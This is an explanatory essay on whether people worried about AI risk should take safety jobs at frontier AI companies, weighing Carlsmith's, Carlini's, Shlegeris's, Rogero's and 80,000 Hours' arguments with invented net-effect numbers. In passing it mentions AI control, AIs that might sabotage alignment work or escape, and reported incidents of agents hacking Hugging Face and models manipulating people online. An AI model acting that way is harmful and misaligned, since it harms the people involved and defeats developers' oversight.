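# Why safety researchers work at the companies racing to build AI, and whether the "influence from inside" argument holds up

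## Safety researchers inside the companies racing to build AI

Frontier AI companies, which people in the field also call labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs researchers whose job is to make AI less dangerous. Many of these researchers think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, including human extinction, and some think their own employer could cause it. A common reason they give for working there is the inside-influence argument, that a person worried about AI risk reduces it more by working at a frontier AI company than by staying out.

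### The companies and the race

California enacted SB 53, an AI safety law, in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations. A "large" frontier developer also has revenue above $500 million a year. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

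Critics and insiders alike describe these companies as racing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a hostile reading of the industry's manifestos, describes a contest for market share and investors' cash. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development (AI systems doing the research that produces their successors). The statement says that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

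*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains the pressure to race using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. Racing wins a company the market if its rival slows down, and keeps it from losing the market if its rival races. Each company therefore races whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up worse off than if both had slowed down. American companies and officials make a similar argument about countries, saying that a slowdown at home would hand the lead to China.

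Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, pointed out in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that some competitors profess views that imply they would keep building AI even if everyone else agreed to stop. Other companies' restraint will not persuade a company like that to stop, and an agreement would need some means of enforcement. Much of the case for working inside an AI company starts from the assumption that somebody will build the technology regardless.

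### Safety work and capability work

Capability work aims to make AI more powerful through larger training runs, better algorithms and better data. Safety work, which aims to make AI less dangerous, covers several distinct jobs.

Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue what its developers intend. Some study the mechanisms inside the model (interpretability), some look for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors (scalable oversight), and a few, including Carlsmith, help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Safeguards staff build defences against misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, while security staff protect the model from theft. Dangerous-capability testers find out what a new model could do if it were misused or got out of control. Anthropic illustrated the value of this work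 in April 2026, when it disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Policy staff write the company's own rules for when it may train or release a model, and deal with lawmakers.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Such figures depend heavily on who qualifies. Olson credited OpenAI with roughly 200 safety staff, whereas *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a tally of technical researchers, listed 15 there. Hiring can hardly explain a gap that size, so the two counts must use different definitions.

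The definition is unclear partly because safety work can contribute to capability work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers widely regard RLHF as an alignment technique, but it also turned raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Joe Rogero, who advises engineers against joining any lab, extends the point to other safety research in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*. He argues that scalable oversight relies on building AIs that match or surpass human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Developers can use a test for a dangerous capability as a training target. A researcher who learns how a network works may also see how to make it more efficient.

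Safety research may still do more good than harm. The careers charity 80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF has arguably sped up the field, but guesses in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall. It adds that people who study the question disagree sharply about which research does. Because of the overlap, someone's job title isn't enough to tell how their work affects risk.

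### The puzzle

Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025) that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Carlsmith, in the post announcing the move to Anthropic, gave a double-digit probability that AI would destroy the entire future of the human species. Carlsmith also wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. One reader, Greg Colbourn, replied that the post read as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic.

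The numbers measure different things. As Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The legal threshold for a catastrophe is far lower. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. So Amodei's 25% is not a 25% chance that everyone dies. Still, these differences do little to make it less strange that people who take such risks seriously work at AI companies. An engineer who thought a chemical plant had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the nearest town would not normally apply for a job there.

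There is good evidence that the people at AI companies who warn of catastrophe believe what they say. Skeptics see the warnings as advertising, since a product that could kill everyone must be very impressive, or as a bid for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander argues against this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He also points out that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This evidence doesn't settle whether fear of AI decides where people work, since these jobs also pay extremely well.

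The worry has persisted as the models have improved. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes an Axios report that, in late November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models.

Carlsmith concedes most of the critic's case. He accepts that the benefits of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) do not justify the present risk of building it, and that the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may do so anyway. For anyone who agrees, the question becomes what difference one more worried employee makes, rather than whether the technology should exist. There are at least four different answers.

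### Four claims in one argument

People who make the inside-influence argument often move between these four answers without marking the change. Each needs different things to be true.

Safety researchers can do better research at a lab because they can study unreleased models with more computing power than a university can afford. Their findings also reach products more directly. A researcher about to join a lab's safety team wrote in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* that people at the company have to read, believe and adopt outside work before it makes any system safer, whereas inside the company, a manager is responsible for getting the work adopted.

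For this claim to hold, the research must really need that access, it must reduce risk by more than it speeds up capabilities, and the results must reach the systems that matter, including other companies' systems if the danger may come from them. The first condition is the hardest to defend as a general claim. Redwood Research, an independent group, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, and the labs adopted the idea later. Some outsiders also now have access without being employed by a lab. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic gives some outside evaluators employee-like access. Their role is to check the company's work, though, and researchers who want to run large training experiments on an unreleased model still mostly need to be on the staff.

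This claim does not depend on researchers influencing anyone. A researcher whose managers ignored every warning could still publish a method that made the next model safer.

Safety researchers inside a company can try to steer its decisions, such as whether to delay a release, how much computing power to give safety work, and which laws to support. According to Rogero, an employee who wants to do this has to reach a position of influence without absorbing the company's outlook, push the company to act against its economic incentives, and then survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Rogero thinks people have already tried this and failed because of the incentives.

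For the influence argument to hold, safety researchers must also change what the company would have done anyway, since a careful choice that management already favoured is no evidence of their influence. The gain must also survive competition between companies. If one company holds a model back for three months and a rival releases an equally dangerous one in the meantime, the world may be no safer. Even 80,000 Hours, which recommends these jobs, says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

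As companies keep more of their strongest models in-house, outsiders may not learn of a danger until late, so it could help to have worried employees who can warn them. Such an employee has to be senior enough to see the evidence. Rogero expects companies to restrict the most sensitive information to a few trusted staff, and doubts that a newcomer would be among them. The evidence also has to be clear enough to convince a politician or journalist who has never trained a model, and someone outside has to be able to act on it. SB 53 gives some legal protection to employees who report certain risks, but a company can still move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, so the law cannot ensure that they will be able to give a second warning.

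This conflicts with steering, because an employee who wants to take part in the next decision has a reason to keep quiet about this one.

People can also raise an alarm without leaking. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public warning, had 1,171 signatories. But Amodei was one of them, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording. The warning is therefore weak evidence about what happens when staff want to say something their employer would rather keep quiet.

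**Keeping the careful company ahead.** If one company is more responsible than its rivals, perhaps strengthening it makes everyone safer. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". As part of it, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that the method works better for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

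So the company must be more careful than its rivals, and must stay so when caution becomes expensive. Its lead must also change what rivals do, and that change must do more good than the acceleration does harm. There is some evidence besides Amodei's word that rivals respond. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to hold back a model seems to have prompted similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But even Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic staying careful at crippling cost to its business. As the new recruit noticed, the claim also cannot be true of every lab at once, so most of the people relying on it must be wrong. Where it is true, it applies to far more than safety work, since a salesperson or a chip engineer at the careful company would be helping too.

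Strictly speaking, only steering and alarm-raising are influence, because in both one person's judgement changes what others do about the danger. The distinction matters because people often use evidence for one claim to support another. It would be a mistake, for example, to conclude from a good interpretability paper that safety staff can stop a release, or from a release that went ahead over their objections that their research was useless. For any of the four claims to hold up, the person must also achieve more than they could elsewhere, and more than the next candidate would have in the same job.

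Both sides could agree on everything so far and still disagree on three questions. The first is how much safety staff change what companies decide. The steering claim depends on this directly, and the careful-company claim also depends on it, since somebody has to keep the company careful. The second is whether the job changes what safety staff believe. Each of the four claims could be true when a person joins and false two years later, and noticing the change requires undistorted judgement. The third is what resignations show about those who stay. A colleague who quits in protest may have seen that the argument fails, or may have had a different job, a different estimate of the risk or a better offer, and people draw opposite lessons from the same departures.

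## The case for working inside

In his essay on joining Anthropic, Carlsmith takes the critics' objections one at a time, answers some, and admits that others still have force.

### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited the work, and that the work would matter more as models began to outperform people.

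He raises an obvious objection himself, which is that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their spec, so better wording would not help much. On this view, writing "do not take over the world" is easy, but building a model that obeys is hard. Some people think the wording is hard too, but they expect developers to fail first at making models obey, so they also want the effort to go into obedience.

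Carlsmith gives this objection some weight but has several replies. A model could obey its spec and still cause a catastrophe, much as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he wished for. A lot of behaviour falls between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience, and there the spec's wording could make a difference. A spec's content may also affect how easily developers can get a model to follow it. Specs matter for other dangers too, such as people who want to use AI to seize power. He adds that he would not be surprised if specs turned out to matter in ways he has not thought of. This last reason is the weakest because, as one reader replied, it would also justify any number of other unexplored projects.

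He also had a motive that didn't depend on the spec mattering. He had spent years writing about AI development from a distance, including a series of essays on how to solve alignment, and he wanted to find out what he was missing. He expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay.

Critics also say that frontier AI companies do more harm than good, mainly by speeding up the race, and that nobody should work for one. Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. It can set standards that other companies copy, run alignment research on the most capable models and publish the results, show officials and the public frightening behaviour in its own systems, and lobby for regulation or a pause. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race. He also feels worse when he imagines the AI industry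 without Anthropic. He admits in a footnote that this thought experiment can mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would all be working elsewhere, perhaps to better effect.

Carlsmith does not treat the question as decisive, though. As a first approximation, an employee of a harmful organization should expect to add to the harm, because most work strengthens what the organization already does. But a particular job can reduce the harm. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there, both for the good they do and as a matter of principle. His evidence is his own judgement of people he knows, so it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that anyone's safety work at an AI company helps. Even so, a company can be harmful without every job in it being harmful.

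Some people hope for what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, which means getting companies and countries to slow or stop frontier AI development, preferably with enforcement. They argue that outsiders are better placed to work for it, since the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but many versions of it only provide time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks companies can promote restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation, so he doubts that everyone who wants a pause should stay outside.

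Carlsmith has less to say to critics who complain that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI risk. They argue that this concentration encourages groupthink, discourages criticism of the company, and leaves the whole field exposed if the company goes wrong. Carlsmith calls this a real concern and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" by adding to the concentration.

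Carlsmith also thinks it was bad that Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, in which former employees promised not to criticize the company. Anthropic has since dropped them. There is some evidence that early investors got the impression that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capability. Carlsmith says that if the company made that promise and broke it, people should have less confidence in its safety promises. He had also heard that staff overestimate how far the company will put safety ahead of commercial pressure, and he planned to judge that for himself after he joined.

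Carlsmith thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. People may get lucky and find that controlling it requires no great scientific advance. Otherwise they would have to use weaker AIs to make that advance very quickly, while struggling to check the AIs' work and without knowing whether the AIs were sabotaging it. He spent a good part of a year working out a version of this plan, which left him more pessimistic.

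Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thinks these concessions imply less than critics suppose. In his view, a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company do what Anthropic is doing, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic should shut down on its own while others carried on, still less that nobody worried about AI should work there. He does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. The essay is least informative about whether he could do more good elsewhere. He says that much of his uncertainty concerns his other options, but declines to discuss them. One critic suggested that he might achieve more by working towards an international treaty.

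### Advice for other people

Carlsmith was explaining one decision, while 80,000 Hours advises strangers and sums up its view as "it's complicated". Its guidance, which it substantially rewrote in August 2024, recommends technical safety research, some governance work, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security. The charity thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. In its view, most other jobs, from training larger models to sales and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and so bring dangerous AI closer. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good.

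A company's conduct matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting a powerful model from thieves is useful however irresponsible its owner is, but that the usefulness of communications work depends on how responsible the company is.

80,000 Hours distinguishes between kinds of acceleration. Larger training runs have driven much of the progress in AI, so work on them probably does the most to shorten the time left for safety research, while building applications on a finished model does less. Some argue that slowing down now could backfire. If computing power keeps growing in the meantime, developers might later advance suddenly, which would give everyone less time to adapt. The organization takes this argument seriously but still considers it "pretty reasonable" to avoid work whose main effect is acceleration, at least until somebody knows how to build such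 systems safely.

Part of 80,000 Hours' case for working at a frontier AI company is that the job helps people's careers. They learn quickly, meet many of those who will shape AI, and gain a credential. 80,000 Hours thinks these advantages can matter more to someone early in a career than anything they achieve in the job. The advantages may count for less with governments and independent evaluators, who might worry about a former employee's loyalties, particularly if that person still owns shares.

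Joining a company is also easier to undo than some of the alternatives. In *Career Update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) gave this as one of three reasons for moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. He left DeepMind because its leadership had made it increasingly difficult to publish his work on security flaws in AI models. He could have founded a security nonprofit, which several funders might have supported, or looked for a university post. But he would have had to commit to either for at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time. If Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months, and "no one but me is worse off for it". His most important reason was the chance to influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others.

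Being able to leave makes a mistaken decision to join less serious, and it suits people who, like Carlsmith, want to see a company from the inside before they judge it. But a researcher who resigns after a year cannot take back what they added to the company's capabilities or reputation. Leaving may also get harder with time. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because the pay is so high and the company rewards them for staying.

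### A few people at a careless company

Carlsmith and Carlini both chose a company that they thought took safety fairly seriously. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that worried staff could matter even at a company that did not. He imagines a rushed developer that pays lip service to AI risk but largely ignores the possibility that its models might work against it. Ten of its employees are seriously concerned. They have little political capital and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and they keep their jobs only while tolerating them is easier than firing them.

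Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from an AI company even if their colleagues would reverse any safety measure that used many resources or slowed others down. Within those limits, the ten could make it harder for a model to escape, collect evidence of danger that might change minds, or do alignment research. Sympathetic people outside could help by designing methods that need few enough resources for such a company to use. Shlegeris thinks every major developer should have some people like this.

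Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, expects less from insiders. In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, he objected that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work. He still sees a need for people who can get things done inside a company. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that his own team's main difficulty was now to "land the obvious useful thing inside a complicated organisation", rather than to find the ideal approach. Outsiders can do much of the thinking for such a team, but they cannot get its ideas adopted inside the company.

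If Shlegeris is right, joining a careless company may do more good than joining a careful one. One participant in the discussion exempted Anthropic from the argument because it already has many people who would try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more would add much less. 80,000 Hours instead advises people to prefer a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them. A worried employee at a careless company would have few colleagues doing the same work, but more trouble getting anyone to listen.

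### Replaceability

How much a new employee adds also depends on who would otherwise have the job. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) sets out this idea, known as replaceability, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Suppose a graduate takes a job at a charity and saves ten lives a week. Many people apply for such jobs, and if she had turned it down, somebody slightly less efficient would have taken it and saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

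The same reasoning applies to harm. MacAskill imagines Sophie taking a well-paid job as an engineer at a petrochemical company so she can give away much of her salary. If she refused, somebody else would do the work, and the company would emit at least as much carbon dioxide, since her replacement would probably care less about the climate. Her taking the job harms nobody and helps the people who benefit from her donations. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

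A safety researcher at an AI company bears less responsibility for the harm from the company's progress if somebody else would have helped it advance anyway. But somebody else would probably have done the safety research too, so to be consistent, the researcher should also get less credit for that work.

The risk of human extinction from AI resembles MacAskill's climate example in one respect. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so an engineer who reduces total emissions benefits everyone. MacAskill contrasts this with financial speculation, where a trader who does less damage than her replacement would have done still harms different people, some of whom would have been better off without her. Extinction risk also falls on everyone, so an employee who lowered it would give no potential victim grounds for complaint. Misuse of AI is more like the trading case, because a change to a model's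 safeguards could protect some people while exposing others.

A person can object to a job regardless of its results. MacAskill discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of George, who opposes chemical weapons and gets a job offer from a factory that makes them. If he refuses, a far more zealous person will take his place. Williams thought that George still had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this, but replies that people can be mistaken about what their commitments require. Somebody who opposes oil companies only because they damage the climate has no such reason to turn down a job there that would reduce the damage. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm that he hated in order to fund Karl Marx.

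MacAskill does not extend this defence to careers he calls reprehensible, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He classes working at an oil company as merely controversial. People who think AI companies are gambling with everyone's life may well consider working there reprehensible, and then the job would be unacceptable whatever a replacement would do.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retreated from the charity's earlier emphasis on replaceability. It suggested asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and noted that a person who fits a job well is probably hard to replace. In its guidance on AI companies, 80,000 Hours rejects replaceability as an excuse for harmful work, partly because the person a company prefers to hire will probably do the harmful work better too.

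### One person's net effect

A short formula can hold most of these considerations:

**Net effect = (S − R) − (A + L) − B**

- **S** is the amount by which the person's safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe.
- **R** is the amount by which the likely replacement's work would reduce it.
- **A** is the harm from any acceleration that the person adds, beyond what the replacement would add.
- **L** is the harm from any extra legitimacy that the person gives the company. Carlsmith worries that safety researchers who join may lead the public to trust a company too much, and he wrote his essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was.
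- **B** is the good that the person would do in their best outside job, again compared with whoever would otherwise do it.

Let one point stand for a one-in-a-million change in the chance that everyone dies. The numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A researcher's safety work at the company is worth 10 points, and the work of whoever would otherwise be hired is worth 6, so the gain is 4. Subtracting 1 point for speeding up AI development and half a point for lending the company legitimacy leaves 2.5. The best outside job is worth 2, so the net effect of joining is +0.5. With about eight billion people alive, that is 4,000 lives saved on average, which may seem enough reason to take the job.

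Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer:

| Change to the invented numbers | Net effect |
|---|---|
| No change | +0.5 |
| The replacement's work is worth 7, not 6 | −0.5 |
| The researcher's work is worth 9, not 10 | −0.5 |
| Acceleration costs 2, not 1 | −0.5 |
| The outside job is worth 3, not 2 | −0.5 |
| The replacement's work is worth only 2 | +4.5 |
| Speeding up this company reduces risk by 1 | +2.5 |

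Nobody can estimate such quantities to within one part in a million, so a researcher who closely resembles the next candidate cannot know whether joining helps or harms. Someone with a rare skill can be more confident of the answer. If the replacement's work were worth only 2 points, a one-point error in any of the other numbers would not change whether joining helps or harms.

The last row represents the belief that one company is much more careful than its rivals. Someone who believes this would count acceleration as a reason to take the job, so two people could agree on every other number and still disagree about whether to join.

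Estimates are even less reliable when most of the benefit depends on a rare event, such as being present when a careless company is about to make a terrible mistake. Suppose the researcher's 4-point advantage over the replacement comes from a one-in-twenty chance of doing 80 points of good. If the true chance is one in thirty, a difference few people could detect, the advantage falls to about 2.7 points and the net effect to about −0.8.

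The formula also leaves out what the rejected candidate does instead. If they do one extra point of safety work elsewhere, the net effect rises from +0.5 to +1.5. If they join a rival's capability team and do one point of harm, it falls to −0.5.

### Precautions against bias

In the invented example, a researcher whose work was worth 9 points would take a job they should refuse if they overrated that work by just one point. They would also receive the salary, which gives them a financial reason to overrate it. Some supporters of working inside acknowledge this danger and suggest ways to guard against it.

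Ben Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed the influence of peers and the need to keep questioning one's own motives in Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. 80,000 Hours itself advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't only talk to people whose incomes depend on its success, and suggests that researchers might spend some working time with an outside safety group. It also advises them to notice if their job changes. The charity has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles instead.

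Carlsmith had published many of his views on AI before joining Anthropic, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his colleagues. But he would not promise to resist every shift toward Anthropic's views, because he might learn something there. That is reasonable, although it leaves him with no simple way to tell whether he has learned something or just absorbed his colleagues' views.

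Carlsmith also negotiated in advance for the freedom to speak. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. Otherwise he can write what he likes, including about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He agreed to keep the communications staff informed about his plans for AI-related writing, and he showed them the essay before publishing it. He still expects some friction, since colleagues can exert pressure without any formal rule, and he says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing as he wished. Carlini also got assurances that he could work on the safety problems he cared about, but he admitted he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same.

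Some researchers set conditions for leaving as another safeguard. Carlini, who advises people never to trust a company completely, committed to a single year. He did not expect fully general AI within two or three years, and said he should probably rethink everything if that began to look possible. Carlsmith promised to admit it and leave if he concluded he had made a mistake, though he thought he was more likely to leave because he had found better work. These commitments are sincere but loose, because each man judges for himself whether his condition has been met.

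Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, has said he would stop development at an AI company he ran if a model could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies and governments would respond or dismiss it and carry on.

Financial incentives are harder to guard against. Carlsmith intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. One reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train or release, and someone in that position should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

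Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, and greatest for the company's leaders. He thought refusing shares would remove much of it, though an employee without shares might still keep quiet to protect a salary. But if he accepted them, he could give a lot of the money away. He also cared about his own security, his family, and the freedom to fund his own projects, and acknowledged that not all of these reasons were altruistic. He decided to accept the shares for now, assuming he stayed long enough for them to vest, or become his to keep. He might give them up later if his influence grew or his view of the downsides changed, though he would be giving up more money if the company prospers in the meantime.

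An Anthropic employee who owned shares said they had never noticed the shares affecting them when they argued for something that would cost the company money. Another participant answered that people are often unaware of what influences their decisions. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them, but thought their social circle and secure, prestigious job biased them far more than the shares did.

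Some employees pledge to give their shares away. One at Anthropic described a legally binding pledge to donate half, and expected to donate most of the rest. The company matches such gifts three to one for early employees, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. MacAskill had recommended public declarations and legal deeds for a related purpose, to stop people who took lucrative jobs in order to give to charity from keeping the money. A pledge limits what employees can gain personally, but they still have a reason to care about the share price, because their chosen charities receive more if the company does well, and a three-to-one match quadruples that amount.

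Carlsmith raised the possibility that companies could pay safety staff entirely in cash, about as much as their colleagues receive in cash and shares combined. That would remove the shares without making safety jobs less attractive than capability jobs. If safety staff gave up their shares without extra cash in return, they would take a large pay cut, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capability work instead.

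## The case for staying out or leaving

Paying safety staff in cash would not satisfy critics who think researchers should refuse these jobs. Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer, now works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race to superintelligence. When software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier AI company, he always says no.

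### Research that helps the company carry on

Rogero's June 2025 essay starts from the premise that frontier companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable. He thinks most of the safety work done there will help the company keep building bigger models, or give it an excuse to, while the hard part of alignment remains unsolved. He doesn't predict that managers will force safety researchers into capability work. He credits the companies with some landmark research, including much of the world's work on interpretability. But they put far more effort into capability, and he expects a company to use any safety result that can serve that effort. A researcher who discovers something important may also be under contract not to take it elsewhere.

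He judges a company by whether it could notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop until it understood more. He thinks every major company fails this test. In the net-effect formula, he puts the value of one more safety researcher near zero and the harm from acceleration well above it.

Rogero supports many kinds of alignment research, and thinks interpretability is probably worth pursuing even if it helps somebody train a smarter model. But he would rather people did this research outside frontier companies. He argues that anyone who can get hired by one is probably good enough to do strong research at an independent group such as Redwood Research, or to work on policy, where he thinks the need is greatest.

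One reader asked how a company could align its models if it employed no alignment researchers. Rogero answered that its capability researchers could apply published methods themselves, if good enough methods existed. This seems doubtful given Rohin Shah's experience at Google DeepMind, where a dedicated safety team struggles to get even obvious measures adopted. Rogero argues more convincingly that alignment researchers could not hold a company back for long. He expects investors would abandon Anthropic if it fell behind its rivals, so it could not keep following advice to stop.

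Another reader thought the essay far too fatalistic, arguing that if the companies have even a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, someone who raised it to 20.01% would have done something extraordinary. A third participant replied that outside researchers might have an 80% chance of succeeding if they had long enough, so anyone who speeds the companies up uses up valuable time.

Even a slight speedup of the race can cancel the good a safety researcher does inside a company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance the companies press ahead and a 10% chance the world waits for the outside researchers. The chance of success is 20% if the companies press ahead and 80% if the world waits, which makes it 26% overall. A new employee who raises the companies' chance of success to 20.01% adds 0.009 percentage points to the overall figure. If the same person also speeds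 the race up enough to cut the chance of waiting from 10% to 9.985%, the gain disappears.

The second reader's main complaint was that Rogero treats it as common sense that the companies will fail where slower work outside could succeed, which many people who fear extinction don't believe. The complaint is fair. If the companies have almost no chance of succeeding, "always no" follows easily. If they have a 20% chance, he would need to show how much a single safety researcher speeds things up, and he doesn't try. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes opinions of Anthropic depend on much the same question. He writes that the company looks great to someone who thinks its approaches can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem goes well beyond them.

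### Waiting to sound the alarm

Rogero is more sympathetic to keeping someone inside who could warn the public, but he doubts that a new recruit would be senior enough to see the evidence. Some people already at the companies say privately that they would speak out if they saw imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do.

A commenter in another discussion suggested getting around this by taking a capability job. Safety staff may not hear about everything the company is developing, so a worried person could see more from that job, and colleagues might find an engineer's warning harder to dismiss than one from the safety team. But the person would have to spend years speeding up AI development to be there when it went wrong.

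Managers can keep a known whistleblower away from sensitive projects, so an employee probably gets only one chance to give a warning and has to wait for the right moment. Rogero fears that the employee will wait too long for the warning to matter.

Insiders may not recognize the moment either. Rogero doesn't expect a single tipping point, and he thinks there is already plenty of evidence of recklessness for those able to see it. Since that evidence hasn't been enough, an insider can only guess what would convince a politician. Events in 2026 give this doubt some support. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) lists incidents in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models manipulated people online. These incidents became public without a leak, yet the companies were still racing when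 Benton wrote about them in September.

Remmelt Ellen, another critic of the companies, thinks insiders should stop waiting for a sign of extinction risk and report the harm they can see now. Examples in Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* and the discussion below it include copyrighted books in training data and the use of untested systems in hospitals. Courts and journalists already know how to handle such evidence, so this approach largely avoids the problem of clarity. But an employee who followed the advice might use their one chance to give a warning on something other than the danger they joined the company to address.

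Rogero saw some value in insiders. In comments he wrote before the essay, he said he had moved somewhat towards wanting a few competent, safety-minded people at the major companies, so that the safety movement would have some idea of what was happening if secrecy grew. He had in mind a single well-placed whistleblower with evidence of an obvious and immediate threat, perhaps involving biological or nuclear weapons. About one more researcher going to Anthropic, he wrote, "Probably not." His view is fairly close to that of Buck Shlegeris, whose ten people on the inside work at a company that has hardly anyone like them.

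### Lending the company a good name

A safety researcher who does useful work and never works on capabilities could still speed up the race. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps a company lobby politicians, sell to consumers and recruit idealistic capability researchers. He calls this safety-washing. If a respected safety team persuades a gifted engineer to join, and the engineer makes the next model more powerful, the team has contributed to that model.

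*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a career that fits this pattern. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely out of a belief that its founders understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh trained models to use computers and later led a team building research infrastructure. This example shows that the effect is real, though not how common it is.

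Ellen also blamed 80,000 Hours for sending people to the companies. Its job board described its listings as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, but some were for prompt engineers and IT support staff. Another participant suggested that the companies' reputations benefited from their association with a charity known for doing good. 80,000 Hours denied that safety research at the companies did more harm than good, and said some other jobs there were worth listing as career steps. But it took down two of the listings Ellen had complained about. It also restored links to its advice on the risks, saying it had removed them by accident.

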